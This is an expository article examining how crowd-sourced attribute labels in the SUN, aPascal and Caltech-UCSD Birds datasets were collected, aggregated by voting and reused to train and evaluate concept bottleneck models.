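Most uses of the SUN labels combine the three votes. Patterson and colleagues count an attribute as present if at least two workers marked it and as absent if nobody did. They did not require all three votes because this would have removed too many examples of rare attributes. They graded five positive and five negative scenes for each attribute and found that about 95% of the positives were reasonable.

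Voting removes stray clicks well, but it may do little for attributes that people tend to miss. Suppose each worker notices a present attribute 54% of the time, as in the table above, and workers err independently. The attribute then gets two or three votes in 55% of cases, one vote in 35% and none in 10%. A majority vote would miss about 45% of present attributes, hardly fewer than one worker alone. The trusted workers probably noticed more, which would make the votes more useful.

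It is also doubtful that the workers' mistakes were independent. If they were, nearly all the attributes with two votes would be correct, because two people would rarely click on the same wrong picture by accident. The graders' 95% suggests that some mistakes are shared, perhaps because several workers misread a definition in the same way. The comparison is not exact, since this sample gave rare attributes the same weight as common ones.

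Patterson and colleagues excluded images with a single vote for an attribute from their classifier tests, because the attribute tends to be neither clearly present nor clearly absent in them. A picture with a little rust in one corner, for example, might get one vote for "rusty". Leaving these images out makes the training data cleaner, but it also makes the test easier because the most ambiguous cases are gone.

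Leaving out the one-vote cases is awkward because a developer training a concept bottleneck model usually needs a value for every attribute of every image. A majority rule would count these cases as 0, but in the illustration above, the attribute is really present in about three-quarters of them. It may be better to use the share of votes as a measure of confidence, so that one vote out of three becomes 0.33. Developers can do this because Hays Lab's release of the *SUN Attribute Database* (2011) includes all three workers' annotations for each image.

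Another option is to ask an additional worker about disputed labels, as researchers did for a set of attribute labels on ImageNet pictures. They sent every disputed case to a fourth worker under tighter quality control. They accepted an answer if three of the four workers agreed, and otherwise kept the case as "ambiguous" instead of recording a zero. The extra answers cut the number of ambiguous labels by almost 60%.

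### Agreement beyond chance

Agreement between annotators has the same problem as accuracy when positive labels are rare. Suppose two people each mark 8% of the photographs at random, without looking at them. On average, they will both mark 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.6% of the photographs and both leave 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.6% unmarked, so they will agree on about 85% of the labels.

The standard correction is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

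κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator kept the same overall share of positives but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, give the usual rule of thumb that values above 0.6 indicate high agreement and those below 0.4 disagreement.

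In the earlier illustration with 10,000 labels, two workers who make independent mistakes would agree on about 92% of the labels. They would agree on 85.3% by chance, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.46. Since each worker misses nearly half of the attributes that are present, this moderate value describes their labeling better than the 92% agreement does.

The same formula shows why aPascal's 84.1% agreement among workers is hard to interpret. The table is based on the assumption that both annotators mark the same share of labels as positive.

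| Share of positive labels (invented) | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa at 84.1% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.68 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.62 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.12 |
| 8% | 85% | −0.08 |

If 30% of the labels are positive, the workers agreed well, but if only 10% are, they did little better than chance. A low share is plausible because many of the 64 attributes apply to only a few kinds of object (a mug has no snout, engine or saddle). Some of the agreement would then come from easy decisions, such as leaving "jet engine" blank for a cat, which is little evidence that workers agreed on harder ones.

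Calculating kappa separately for each attribute would be better still. "Smoke" has barely 100 positive examples among SUN's 14,340 scenes, so two people clicking at random at that rate would agree more than 98% of the time. For an attribute present in half the scenes, two people clicking at random half the time would agree only 50% of the time. A single agreement percentage for the whole dataset combines these different cases.

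Some statisticians think kappa is misleading when one answer is very common. Zec and colleagues had three people classify 57 clinical trials by whether each had assigned individuals or whole communities to treatments. The three agreed 84.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the aPascal workers, but kappa was only 0.04. Zec and colleagues call this a paradox and recommend another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.88 for the same data. Unlike kappa's, AC1's estimate of chance agreement gets smaller as one answer becomes more common.

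For attribute labels, though, kappa's low value is usually more informative. In the clinical trials, one evaluator put all 57 in the "individual" group and the others put 53 and 51 there, so they agreed mainly on the common answer and hardly at all on the exceptions. With attributes, the exceptions are the positive labels, which are what a concept model is supposed to learn. AC1 would also give a score of about 0.83 to the two people who clicked on 8% of the pictures at random without looking. A simple check that avoids choosing between the statistics is to measure the share of one annotator's positives that the other also marked, which is 8% for the two random clickers.

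### Reuse as concept labels

Researchers who test concept-based models often treat these labels as fact. Panousis and Marcos (*Clarity*, 2026) chose SUN and the Caltech birds because both have "gold-standard" labels for each image, which larger, automatically labelled datasets lack. They describe SUN's attributes as highly visual apart from a few such as "scary", "research" and "stressful". There are more exceptions if we count all 36 functions, which workers could mark without seeing the activity.

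Panousis and Marcos compared two ways of predicting the SUN attributes, a small classifier trained on the dataset's labels and CLIP, a vision-language model, which is trained on images with text and can score how well a phrase fits an image. They measured mean average precision, which is high when a method ranks the images that have an attribute above those that don't. The classifier scored 74%, and CLIP, without training on the labels, scored 32%.

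CLIP may be worse at recognising these attributes, but the labelling rules probably also contribute to the gap. A classifier trained on SUN can learn that an empty church counts as "praying", whereas CLIP receives only the word. The trained classifier can also learn the workers' habits, including what they tend to overlook, which raises its score on a test set labelled by the same people.

Other researchers give up the main advantage of image-level labels, which is that they record differences between scenes of the same kind. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) uses a per-class summary of the SUN attributes, which removes those differences. Patterson and colleagues had found in their experiments that averaging attributes over a category was "quite lossy".

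Mechanical Turk workers produced the aPascal labels, apparently with one worker spending less than a minute on each object. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024), which used the labels to measure which concepts influence a model's predictions, wrongly attributes them to "human experts".

Feng and colleagues also tested whether a model could replace the annotators. They gave BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, 11 versions of a question such as whether the cat in the picture has a tail. When they counted an attribute as present only if more than five answers were "yes", the model matched 80.7% of the dataset's labels, close to the 81.4% agreement between Farhadi's team and the workers. The model also found 77% of the attributes that workers had marked, which is a more useful result because raw agreement depends so much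 on the share of positives.

With a looser rule that required only two "yes" answers, the program found 95% of them, but its overall match with the labels fell to 51%. Most of the extra positives are probably the program's mistakes. Some may be attributes that a hurried worker missed, like the fur on a cat, but because only one person labeled each object, someone would have to check the photographs again.

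## Caltech-UCSD Birds and labels with a stated certainty

Workers who labelled aPascal objects or SUN scenes could mark an attribute or leave it unmarked, but could not record doubt. Workers on the Caltech-UCSD Birds datasets rated each answer about a bird's appearance as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and the published data includes the rating with each answer. The datasets' creators were building a program that identifies birds by asking non-experts questions, so they needed to know how such people answer, including how often they are wrong.

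### The two versions

The first version, CUB-200, came out in 2010. Its report, *Caltech-UCSD Birds 200*, contrasts it with datasets such as Pascal, whose classes ("bird", "chair") nearly everyone can name. CUB-200 was meant for "subordinate categorization", or telling apart the kinds within one such class. This is hard for people too. In a small test reported in *The Ignorant Led by the Blind* (Branson, Van Horn and colleagues, 2014), expert birders identified about 93% of the birds correctly. A single photograph leaves out the song, behaviour and location, which experts often need.

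The team searched Flickr for each species by name and had Mechanical Turk workers filter the results. In 2011 they released an extended version, CUB-200-2011, with nearly twice as many photographs and the positions of 15 body parts. Caltech warns that some of these photographs are also in ImageNet. The figures for the 2010 version come from *Visipedia Tool Ecosystem for Dataset Curation and Annotation*, a set of slides by Belongie, one of the dataset's makers.

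| | CUB-200 (2010) | CUB-200-2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 6,033 | 11,788 |
| Species | 200 | 200 |
| Attribute groups | 25 | 28 |
| Binary attributes | 288 | 312 |
| Workers answering each attribute question | 3 to 5 | 1 |
| Part locations | None | 15 parts, 5 workers each |

The attributes come from whatbird.com, a website for identifying birds. Belongie compares them to a dichotomous key, a series of either-or questions that biologists use to identify a specimen. An identification tool needs properties that a beginner can see and that differ between species, so this list has nothing like "smelly" or "timid" from Animals with Attributes. Wah and colleagues describe all 312 attributes as visual, but most concern a particular part of the bird, which may not be visible in a given photograph.

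### The annotation form

The form for CUB-200-2011 has one question for each group of attributes, such as "what is the wing color?" Belly colour has 15 options, and overall shape has 14, including "gull-like" and "duck-like". Some questions allow only one option and others allow several. Branson and colleagues count 12 of the first kind and 17 of the second, for a total of 29 groups instead of 28.

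The worker also rates how certain they are of the answer. In one published example, the worker ticks both black and white for the wing and chooses "definitely". *Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop*, a second paper from 2011, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, adds that workers could choose "not visible" if the photograph did not show the part.

Each option becomes a separate binary attribute, so the answer about the black and white wing produces 15 labels, two set to 1 and thirteen set to 0. Across the dataset, about 330,000 answers produced nearly 3.7 million labels.

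Errors therefore often come in pairs. A worker who picks "duck-like" for a gull-like bird creates both a false 1 and a false 0. The same thing happens with colour names. If one person calls a belly brown and another calls it buff (a pale yellowish brown), they disagree on two attributes, though they may have seen the same colour.

According to the README file that Wah and colleagues supply with the data, each label is stored as a line giving an image, an attribute, a 0 or 1 for whether the worker thought the attribute was present, a certainty code and the time taken. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (2023) lists the codes as 1 for "not visible", 2 for "guessing", 3 for "probably" and 4 for "definitely". The following table shows some invented answers in this format.

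| Worker's answer | Attribute | Present? | Certainty code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing is black and white, definitely | black wing | 1 | 4 |
| (same answer) | red wing | 0 | 4 |
| Belly is buff, guessing | buff belly | 1 | 2 |
| (same answer) | blue belly | 0 | 2 |
| Leg is not visible | yellow leg | 0 | 1 |

The worker marked "red wing" 0 after looking at the wing and seeing no red, but marked "yellow leg" 0 without seeing the leg, which may well be yellow. Only the certainty code distinguishes the two cases, so a developer who loads the 0s and 1s without the codes treats every attribute of a hidden part as absent.

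The numbering also makes "not visible" (code 1) look like the lowest level of confidence, although a worker can be completely sure that a leg is behind a branch. It is safer to treat code 1 as a missing value and the other three codes as a scale.

The file of part locations also records hidden parts, using a visibility field that is 0 when a part is out of view. Different workers supplied the part locations and the attributes, so the two records can conflict. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph of a bird's head for which the worker nevertheless marked attributes of the body and tail.

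### What a certainty rating measures

The worker gives one rating for the whole question, and that rating applies to every label from the question. Someone who is torn between buff and brown may choose "guessing", which also marks the 0 for "blue belly" as a guess, even though the worker had no doubt that the belly wasn't blue. Conversely, a worker who is sure that a wing is black may not have looked for a thin white bar, but the 0 for "white wing" still gets a "definitely". The rating is therefore most informative about the options the worker selected.

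People also guess for different reasons, which the certainty code does not distinguish. Branson and colleagues show the answers for an ivory gull, where workers were sure of the crown and eye colours but very unsure of the leg colour, and for a poor photograph of a whip-poor-will, where workers guessed on many questions. A worker might also see a part clearly but not know what to call its colour.

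The words also don't correspond to known probabilities. Someone who says "probably" might be right 60% or 95% of the time, and different workers may use the word differently. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) trained models on these ratings, trying 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 as the value of "probably". It also collected new labels in which people stated their uncertainty as probabilities.

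Other researchers have avoided choosing a number. *VL-Taboo* (2022), a test of vision-language models, uses only the attributes that workers assigned to an image with "probably" or "definitely". *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) gives a model the attributes and the three certainty words, presented as an ordered scale, and asks it to choose between a few species. Both uses assume only that "definitely" is more reliable than "guessing".

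The choice of cut-off matters because many labels fall below the top rating. In the reduced set of 112 attributes that most concept bottleneck models use, Saralajew and colleagues found that only about 55% of the labels were rated "definitely". A developer who keeps only these loses almost half of the labels, including many zeros that nobody doubted.

### Five workers for parts, one for attributes

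Five workers clicked on the location of each part in CUB-200-2011, and Wah and colleagues took the median position. The median suits this task because workers occasionally click on the wrong part, and one such click out of five barely moves the median. The release includes the individual clicks, so anyone can check how far the workers disagreed.

The attribute answers were not pooled in this way. Wah and colleagues state that one worker answered the attribute questions for each image. This is easy to miss because the file format has room for several workers per image, and the dataset's report mentions releasing annotations from multiple workers, which is true of the part clicks. Branson and colleagues also illustrate the certainty ratings with photographs that have five answers to each question, but those examples probably come from the 2010 version, which also had 25 groups.

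Three to five workers answered each question in the older version, so its 6,033 photographs required at least 450,000 answers, compared with about 330,000 for the 11,788 photographs in the 2011 version.

Annotation time may explain the change, though the makers do not give a reason. An attribute question took 7.6 seconds on average and a part click took 3.0 seconds. At those speeds, the part clicks for CUB-200-2011 took about 740 hours and the attribute answers about 700. Five answers to every attribute question would have taken around 3,500 hours.

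Wah and colleagues warned users that attributes and part locations are subject to more annotation error and more "user subjectivity" than class labels. The two problems need different remedies. More careful workers would make fewer errors, such as giving a colour for a hidden tail, but they might still disagree about whether a bird is brown or buff.

The same passage contains an invitation to other researchers to study how reliable the different kinds of annotation are. The five clicks make this straightforward for part locations. For attributes, the most direct test is to compare two people's answers about the same photograph, but the 2011 data does not allow this. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa need at least two annotators per item, so calculating them would require collecting more labels. The only information about reliability that comes with an individual label is the certainty rating,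 which was given by the same person who chose the label.

### A program that asks about birds

A single unchecked answer was less of a problem for the program the dataset's makers had in mind, which they introduced in *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (2010) as a visual version of twenty questions. The user has a photograph of a bird but cannot name the species. The program can compare hundreds of species, but the computer vision of the time was poor at recognising them. The program therefore asks the user simple questions, such as whether the belly is white, and combines the answers with its own analysis of the photograph.

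Ruling out every species whose field-guide description doesn't match the answers works well only if people always answer in line with the guide. If each yes/no question halves the number of candidates, eight are enough for 200 species. Branson and colleagues simulated users who always agreed with the guide, without any computer vision, and accuracy reached 100% within eight questions. With the answers that Mechanical Turk workers had actually given, accuracy stalled at around 20%, because a single answer that conflicts with the guide permanently eliminates the correct species.

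Their solution was to learn how people answer. The program does not need to know whether a species has a white belly, only how often people who look at photographs of that species say that it does. For a yes/no question, it estimates this as

p(yes | c) = (β × p(yes) + n_yes) / (β + n),

where c is the species, n is the number of answers collected for that species, n_yes is how many of them were "yes", and p(yes) is the share of "yes" answers over all species. The constant β, which Branson and colleagues set to 4, has the effect of adding four imaginary answers that follow the overall average.

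These imaginary answers matter most when a reply is rare. Suppose none of the 29 training photographs of a species received a "yes" for "red belly", and 25% of answers over all species were "yes". The estimated probability of a "yes" for this species is (4 × 0.25 + 0) / (4 + 29), or about 0.03. If a user then says the belly is red, this species becomes much less likely but is not ruled out.

When the user gives an answer a about a photograph x, the program updates the probability of each species by Bayes' rule:

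p(c | x, a) = p(a | c) × p(c | x) / Σ p(a | c′) × p(c′ | x).

The sum in the denominator runs over all species and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The starting value, p(c | x), comes from computer vision.

The vesper sparrow and Brewer's sparrow look very similar, but the vesper sparrow has a streaked breast and Brewer's sparrow a plain one. Suppose a photograph shows a vesper sparrow, but a computer vision model gives Brewer's sparrow a probability of 0.6 and the vesper sparrow 0.4. The percentages below are invented.

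| Question | "Yes" for vesper sparrow | "Yes" for Brewer's sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Is the breast striped? | 70% | 20% |
| Is the belly white? | 70% | 50% |

The user says that the breast is striped. Multiplying gives

vesper: 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28
Brewer's: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

and dividing each by their sum, 0.40, gives 0.70 for the vesper sparrow and 0.30 for Brewer's. The program next asks about the belly. In the evening light it looks buff, so the user says that it is not white:

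vesper: 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21
Brewer's: 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15

The vesper sparrow falls to 0.58 but still ranks first. If the program had used a field guide that listed the vesper sparrow's belly as white, this answer would have eliminated the species.

The same calculation can include the certainty rating that Wah and colleagues let users attach to an answer, as in the 2010 system. The program can use a separate probability p(a | c, r) of the yes or no answer a for each rating r. Suppose that people who are only guessing say "striped" for 50% of vesper sparrows and 40% of Brewer's sparrows. A guessed "yes" to the first question would then give 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for the vesper sparrow and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for Brewer's, so Brewer's would remain more likely. The program learns from data how much weight to give a guess, so nobody has to decide this in advance. But the collected answers must be divided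 among three ratings, which leaves fewer for each estimate. The formula in the 2014 article uses only the yes or no.

To choose a question, the program calculates how much each one is likely to reduce its uncertainty, measured as entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c).

At the start of the example, H is 0.97 bits. Asking about the breast would reduce it by 0.19 bits on average, and asking about the belly by only 0.03, so the program asks about the breast first. The later versions divide this gain by the time people usually need to answer. This method favours questions that people answer consistently and that split the remaining species roughly in half. Over the whole dataset, the program often asked whether the underparts were yellow.

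The method treats a user's answers as independent once the species is known, which is a weakness. A user looking at a bird in deep shade may get the wing, back and crown wrong for the same reason, but the program will count the three answers as separate evidence.

It still worked much better than strict matching. With the learned probabilities, accuracy kept rising as users answered more questions. In one published case, workers called a white belly red and also got the breast and main colour wrong, but the program identified the right species. In a live trial, 20 people with no experience of birding or the program identified 54% of their birds correctly, taking an average of 74 seconds per bird. Five participants also tried whatbird.com, where they took 219 seconds per bird and their answers were further from the right species. Branson and colleagues credit both the program's tolerance of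 wrong answers and its computer vision, but the trial was too small to separate their effects.

For most of their other experiments, the researchers simulated users by replaying the workers' stored answers. Koh and colleagues later simulated interventions on concept bottleneck models in a similar way, but they treated the stored values as corrections. If a worker had called a white belly red, the bird program weighted that answer by how likely a person was to say "red" about that species. A concept bottleneck model has no estimate of how people answer, so if it receives the same label as a correction, it treats the belly as red.

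### Class percentages and field-guide facts

CUB-200-2011 also includes a class-attribute table with 200 rows and 312 columns. Its values run from 0 to 100, and Wah and colleagues define each one in the README as the percentage of the time a person thinks the attribute is present for that class. Apart from the imaginary answers, this is the same quantity as p(yes | c).

The README compares the format to that of Animals with Attributes, but the animal ratings measure association. In the bird table, a 40 for "black wing" means that 40% of the answers about photographs of that species included black.

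A field guide contains a third kind of information: facts about the species, such as that a blue jay's crown is blue. If the table gave 80% for the same attribute, a fifth of the photographs might hide the crown, or some workers might have called the colour grey or clicked carelessly. The percentage combines all of these, and separating them requires the individual answers and their certainty codes.

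Differences within a species also affect the percentages. Male red-winged blackbirds are black with red shoulders and females are streaky brown, so a field guide would describe them separately. If 70% of the photographs show males and every worker answers perfectly, the value for "black wing" will be about 70. That value depends on which birds Flickr users photographed, so a different set of pictures could change it even if the species and the workers' accuracy stayed the same.

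The bird program needs to predict what a user will say, so it helps to have all of this in one number. Someone with a photograph of a female will say "brown", and the table records how often that happens. Branson and colleagues considered instead combining field-guide facts with general statistics on how people describe, say, a blue crown, so that the program could handle a new species without new answers from workers. But they expected the percentages to work better when there were enough answers to estimate them.

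Researchers who reuse the table often read it as a description of the birds. *VL-Taboo* treats each value as the probability that the attribute appears in an image of the class, which is correct only if the workers were right about what they saw. The values are also imprecise, because most species have about 60 photographs with one worker's answers for each. A property that people report half the time could easily come out at 40% or 60%.

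## Turning image labels into class labels by majority vote

Wah and colleagues published one worker's answers about each bird photograph. Most developers of concept bottleneck models train instead on a version that Koh and colleagues prepared in 2020, in which every photograph of a species has the same labels and only 112 of the 312 attributes remain.

Koh and colleagues changed the labels because they found them noisy. For the same species, some workers might report a red belly and others a rufous (reddish-brown) one.

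### The vote and the filter

If more than 50% of the images of a species have an attribute, every image of that species gets a 1 for it. Otherwise, they all get a 0. Koh and colleagues then keep only the attributes that have a 1 for at least ten species. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) followed the same steps in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* and explain that a network would have too few positive examples to learn the rarer attributes.

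The table applies the vote to an invented species with 60 photographs.

| Attribute | Images labelled 1 | Label after the vote | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| black wing | 36 | 1 | 24 |
| white wing | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| buff belly | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| brown belly | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| white belly | 16 | 0 | 16 |

Workers marked "black wing" in 36 of the class's 60 images, so the majority vote sets the label to 1 for all 60 and changes 24 labels from 0. Some of those 24 zeros were probably mistakes. Others may have come from photographs that hide the wing, or from females with brown wings, and the original 0 described these pictures accurately. Koh and colleagues call the approximation "mostly true", and list hidden parts and differences between sexes and ages as exceptions.

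Every worker chose at least one belly colour, but no colour reached half of the images, so the species ends up with no belly colour. This can happen because the vote treats each colour as a separate yes/no attribute instead of picking the most popular one.

A split like 36 to 24 is not unusual. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, compared image-level and class-level labels for 17 of the attributes. Where the class-level label was 1, only 57.5% of the image-level labels agreed. Agreement was higher across all 112 attributes, at 82.5%, probably because most labels are 0 under either system. At that rate, the vote changes about 230,000 of the 1.3 million labels.

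How hidden parts are counted can change the result of a vote. Suppose 28 of 60 workers report yellow legs, 12 report another colour and 20 choose "not visible", which the dataset stores as a 0. Yellow loses with 47% if those zeros count as votes, but wins with 70% if they are excluded. Koh and colleagues used the visibility information in their intervention tests but not in training, and they do not mention hidden parts when describing the vote.

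### The attributes that remain

The filter removed every red attribute, although the 200 species include the cardinal, the scarlet tanager and the vermilion flycatcher. It also removed every green, orange, pink, purple, olive, rufous and iridescent attribute. Of the 112 attributes that remain, 82 describe colour. Eighty of those are brown, grey, yellow, black, white or buff, and the other two are "blue forehead" and "blue crown".

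Distinctive shapes disappeared for the same reason. "Hummingbird-like" was unlikely to apply to ten species, since the dataset has only four species of hummingbird. Of the 14 body shapes, only "duck-like" and "perching-like" remain.

These gaps limit what a person can correct. Someone who sees a red wing that the model has labelled black can set "black wing" to 0, but has no "red wing" to set to 1. The resulting row of zeros for wing colour could also describe a green wing, or a species for which workers never agreed on a wing colour.

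### How later code inherited the labels

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reused the 112 attributes from Koh's paper and noted that they are class-level. Software libraries have since made this version the easiest to use. The bird loader in PyTorch Concepts (*Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*) contains a fixed list of the 112 attribute numbers and downloads finished label files, so developers who use it never run the vote. According to a comment in the code, the files come from a later project's repository because the programmer could not find them in Koh's.

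The loader also stores the species number as a 113th column beside the 112 attributes. A developer who treated every column as a concept would train the bottleneck to predict the species too.

Another version of the PyTorch Concepts loader has an option, off by default, to draw labels at random according to the workers' certainty ratings. The loader converts "not visible" and "guessing" to a probability of 0.5, "probably" to 0.75 and "definitely" to 1. But it reads the attribute values from Koh's processed files, where the vote may have reversed the worker's answer. If a worker was certain that a wing was not black and the vote made the label 1, the loader treats the wing as definitely black.

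A second problem is that the default settings use the same probabilities for a 0 as for a 1, although according to a comment the probability should be flipped when the concept is absent. A label of 0 rated "definitely" therefore always comes out as 1.

Some researchers use more of the original attribute list. Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, trained a model on 293 attributes and made it predict each one from the body part mentioned in the attribute's name.

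### Labels that depend only on the species

After the vote, anyone who knows the species of a bird can look up all 112 of its labels. In the notation of information theory, this is

H(C | Y) = 0,

where C is the list of concept labels, Y is the species, and H(C | Y) is the conditional entropy, or the average uncertainty about C that remains once Y is known. For the "black wing" label in the invented species, the uncertainty before the vote was

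−0.6 × log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.97 bits,

almost as much as for a coin toss. Afterwards it is zero, because all 60 labels are the same. The labels no longer contain anything that differs between two photographs of one species, such as a hidden wing or a female's plumage.

Voting can also make a label far more informative about the species than the workers' answers were. Suppose workers mark "black wing" in 60% of the images of species A and 40% of the images of species B, and a photograph is equally likely to show either species. A single "yes" from a worker makes A more likely than B by only three to two, and an answer provides on average 0.03 bits of information about the species. After a majority vote, every image of A has the label and no image of B does, so the label provides 1 bit, enough to tell the two species apart.

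The vote gives species A a 1 and species B a 0. The label now separates the two species perfectly and provides a full bit of information, over 30 times as much as before the vote. But nobody has re-examined the photographs, and a worker's answer about a new photograph would be as uncertain as before.

### The 2020 results

Koh and colleagues used these labels both to train their bird models and to measure concept error. In the table, "independent" means they trained g and f separately, "sequential" means they trained f on the outputs of g, and "joint" means they trained both together. The standard network predicted the species without any training on concepts.

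| Model | Task error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 9.3% (with a probe) |

The joint model's accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of the standard network's, a smaller loss than some people had expected from a bottleneck. A network that predicted concepts and species side by side did better than either, with a task error of 16.2%, but it does not allow intervention.

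A concept error of 3.4% means about four wrong values out of 112 per photograph. Shin and colleagues report that 80% of the labels are 0, so always answering 0 would give an error of about 20%. The bottleneck models had therefore learned a great deal, but their error rate cannot show whether they had learned to detect wings and bellies or to recognise species.

Suppose a program identifies the species as accurately as the standard network and then copies that species' row of labels. It would make concept errors only in the 17.5% of photographs where it picks the wrong bird. If the wrong species differs from the right one in 20% of the attributes (an invented figure), the concept error is 0.175 × 0.20, or 3.5%. A program with no attribute detectors would then have about the same concept error as the bottleneck models.

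The same calculation makes the standard network's 9.3% harder to interpret. Koh and colleagues obtained it with linear probes and concluded that training a model directly on the concepts helps. However, looking up the labels from the network's species prediction would be more accurate than using the probes.

Another of their experiments is better evidence that training on concepts changes what information a model uses. They cut the birds out of the photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. During training, each species always appeared against one kind of background, such as a forest path, and at test time they shuffled the backgrounds. The standard network's task error rose to 62.7%, while the bottleneck models' errors were between 48.2% and 49.6%.

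Koh and colleagues' explanation is that several species share each concept, so the model is trained on it against several kinds of background. The filter helps by guaranteeing at least ten species for every remaining attribute. But the test moved each bird in one piece, so it does not show whether the "black wing" output depends on the wing or on the rest of the bird. Concept error also roughly doubled, to about 7%, which suggests that the concept predictions still depended partly on the background.

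### Interventions that reveal the species

Koh and colleagues used the voted labels as the corrections in their simulated interventions. They corrected one group of related attributes at a time, such as all the wing colours, and chose the groups in random order. Task error fell as they corrected more groups, but a large reduction required correcting several.

The independent model benefited most from intervention. Koh and colleagues point out that its f was trained on true concept values, which are also what an intervention supplies. On the bird data, the 5,994 training photographs give f only 200 distinct examples, one row of labels per species, so a complete intervention gives it a row it has already seen in training.

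For the sequential and joint models, f takes unbounded scores instead of zeros and ones, so the researchers chose the 5th percentile of the training scores to represent a correct value of 0 and the 95th to represent a 1. A joint model that passed probabilities to f responded better to intervention but had a higher task error before it, 22.4% instead of 19.9%. Part of the difference between the curves therefore comes from how the researchers entered the corrections.

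Shin and colleagues later corrected all the concepts and found that task error fell to 0%. Labels based only on what each photograph shows could not be expected to achieve this, because some photographs hide the parts that distinguish similar species. The error can reach 0% here because, as in Animals with Attributes, each row of labels identifies the class.

An error of 0%, unless it has been rounded down, also means that all 200 species have different rows. If two species had the same row, f would give the same answer for both and misclassify about 0.5% of the test photographs. With 200 different rows, a complete row provides log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits of information, exactly enough to identify one of 200 equally common species.

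The simulated expert in these tests resembles Branson and colleagues' simulated users, who always agreed with a field guide. A birdwatcher using the model would be more like the real workers, whose answers sometimes conflicted with the guide.

Correcting only some of the concepts reveals less. Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 randomly chosen concepts to halve the task error, but only 12 if they started with those the model was least certain about. Most predictions already match the labels, so most random corrections change nothing. With an average of four errors among 112 values, 43 random corrections would fix only one or two.

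The early part of an intervention curve is better evidence than the end, because the model still has to predict most of the row from the photograph. But even a single correction can be unrealistic. If the photograph shows a brown female of a species whose voted label is "black wing", the simulated expert changes the wing to black, although a real person looking at the picture would leave it brown.

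### Corrections for parts that nobody can see

Koh and colleagues tried to make the simulation more realistic by accounting for hidden parts, but they describe this in two ways. According to the main text, they replaced a concept only if it was visible, which would leave the model's prediction for a hidden wing unchanged. In the appendix, they instead report setting all concepts for hidden parts to 0, whatever the species' label.

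The difference matters when a black tern's wing is hidden, since the voted label for that species is "black wing". If the model has already predicted a 1 for this label from the rest of the bird, the first rule keeps the 1 and the second replaces it with a 0. With the 0, the row no longer matches the black tern's, and f may predict another species.

Shin and colleagues tested the second rule on photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly. Intervention should have changed nothing, but the task error rose steadily to more than seven times its starting value. They recommend against setting concepts to zero when a part is not visible.

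Their result also shows how much f relies on complete species rows. A person who sees that the wing is hidden cannot record this, because the only available values are "black" and "not black". Keeping the model's own prediction of the wing color avoids the damage, but the model must have based that prediction on something other than the wing.

### The case for voting

Voting is a sensible way to remove random mistakes, such as stray clicks. If each of 60 workers is right 70% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. No other correction was available without new annotation, because the 2011 dataset has only one worker's answers per photograph. Voting does not correct mistakes that most workers share, such as calling a rufous belly brown.

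The voted labels are also arguably closer to the truth about birds. A black tern's wing is black even when a branch hides it, and a person identifying the species needs to know the wing's color. However, the vote keeps only the most common appearance in the photographs, even when males and females look different, whereas a field guide would describe both.

Most photographs of black terns show black underparts, but some show white ones, and majority voting labels the underparts black in all of them. Shin and colleagues found that, for birds with white underparts, the model tended to name the right species only if it wrongly predicted black underparts. If a person looking at the photograph corrected that prediction to white, the species prediction could become wrong. They warn that majority voting could be unfair to minorities if the labels described people.

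A third defence is that everyone uses the same labels. If two research groups both train on the 112 attributes, they can compare their error rates without worrying that one had cleaner data. This is useful for measuring task error but less so for concept error, since a method that infers attributes from the species can beat one that accurately predicts the attributes visible in each photograph.

Koh and colleagues acknowledged these limitations. They called their intervention results optimistic because the simulation assumes that experts never misidentify a concept and that all birds of a species share the same concept values. The second assumption did not apply to their knee X-rays, because radiologists had assessed each image and two knees with the same arthritis grade could have different concept values. Correcting two concepts in the X-rays reduced the typical error in the predicted grade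 from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3, so the benefits of intervention do not depend entirely on voting.

### Results without the vote

The bird results change sharply when researchers keep the image-level labels. Shin and colleagues retrained their model on them, giving f an extra layer so that it could learn more complicated relationships. Correcting concepts at random no longer reduced the task error, nor did correcting the most uncertain ones first. Even when they used the labels to correct the model's largest mistakes first, the error fell less than with voted labels and began to rise after about ten corrections.

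Workers' mistakes are surely part of the explanation, since some "corrections" replace a right value with a wrong one. But even a correct answer about one photograph can be less useful to f than the prediction it replaces. Suppose again that workers mark "black wing" in 60% of photographs of species A and 40% of photographs of species B. A network that recognises A may learn to predict 0.6, and f can use the difference between 0.6 and 0.4 to tell the species apart. Replacing 0.6 with one worker's 1 removes that clue, because a 1 is common in both species.

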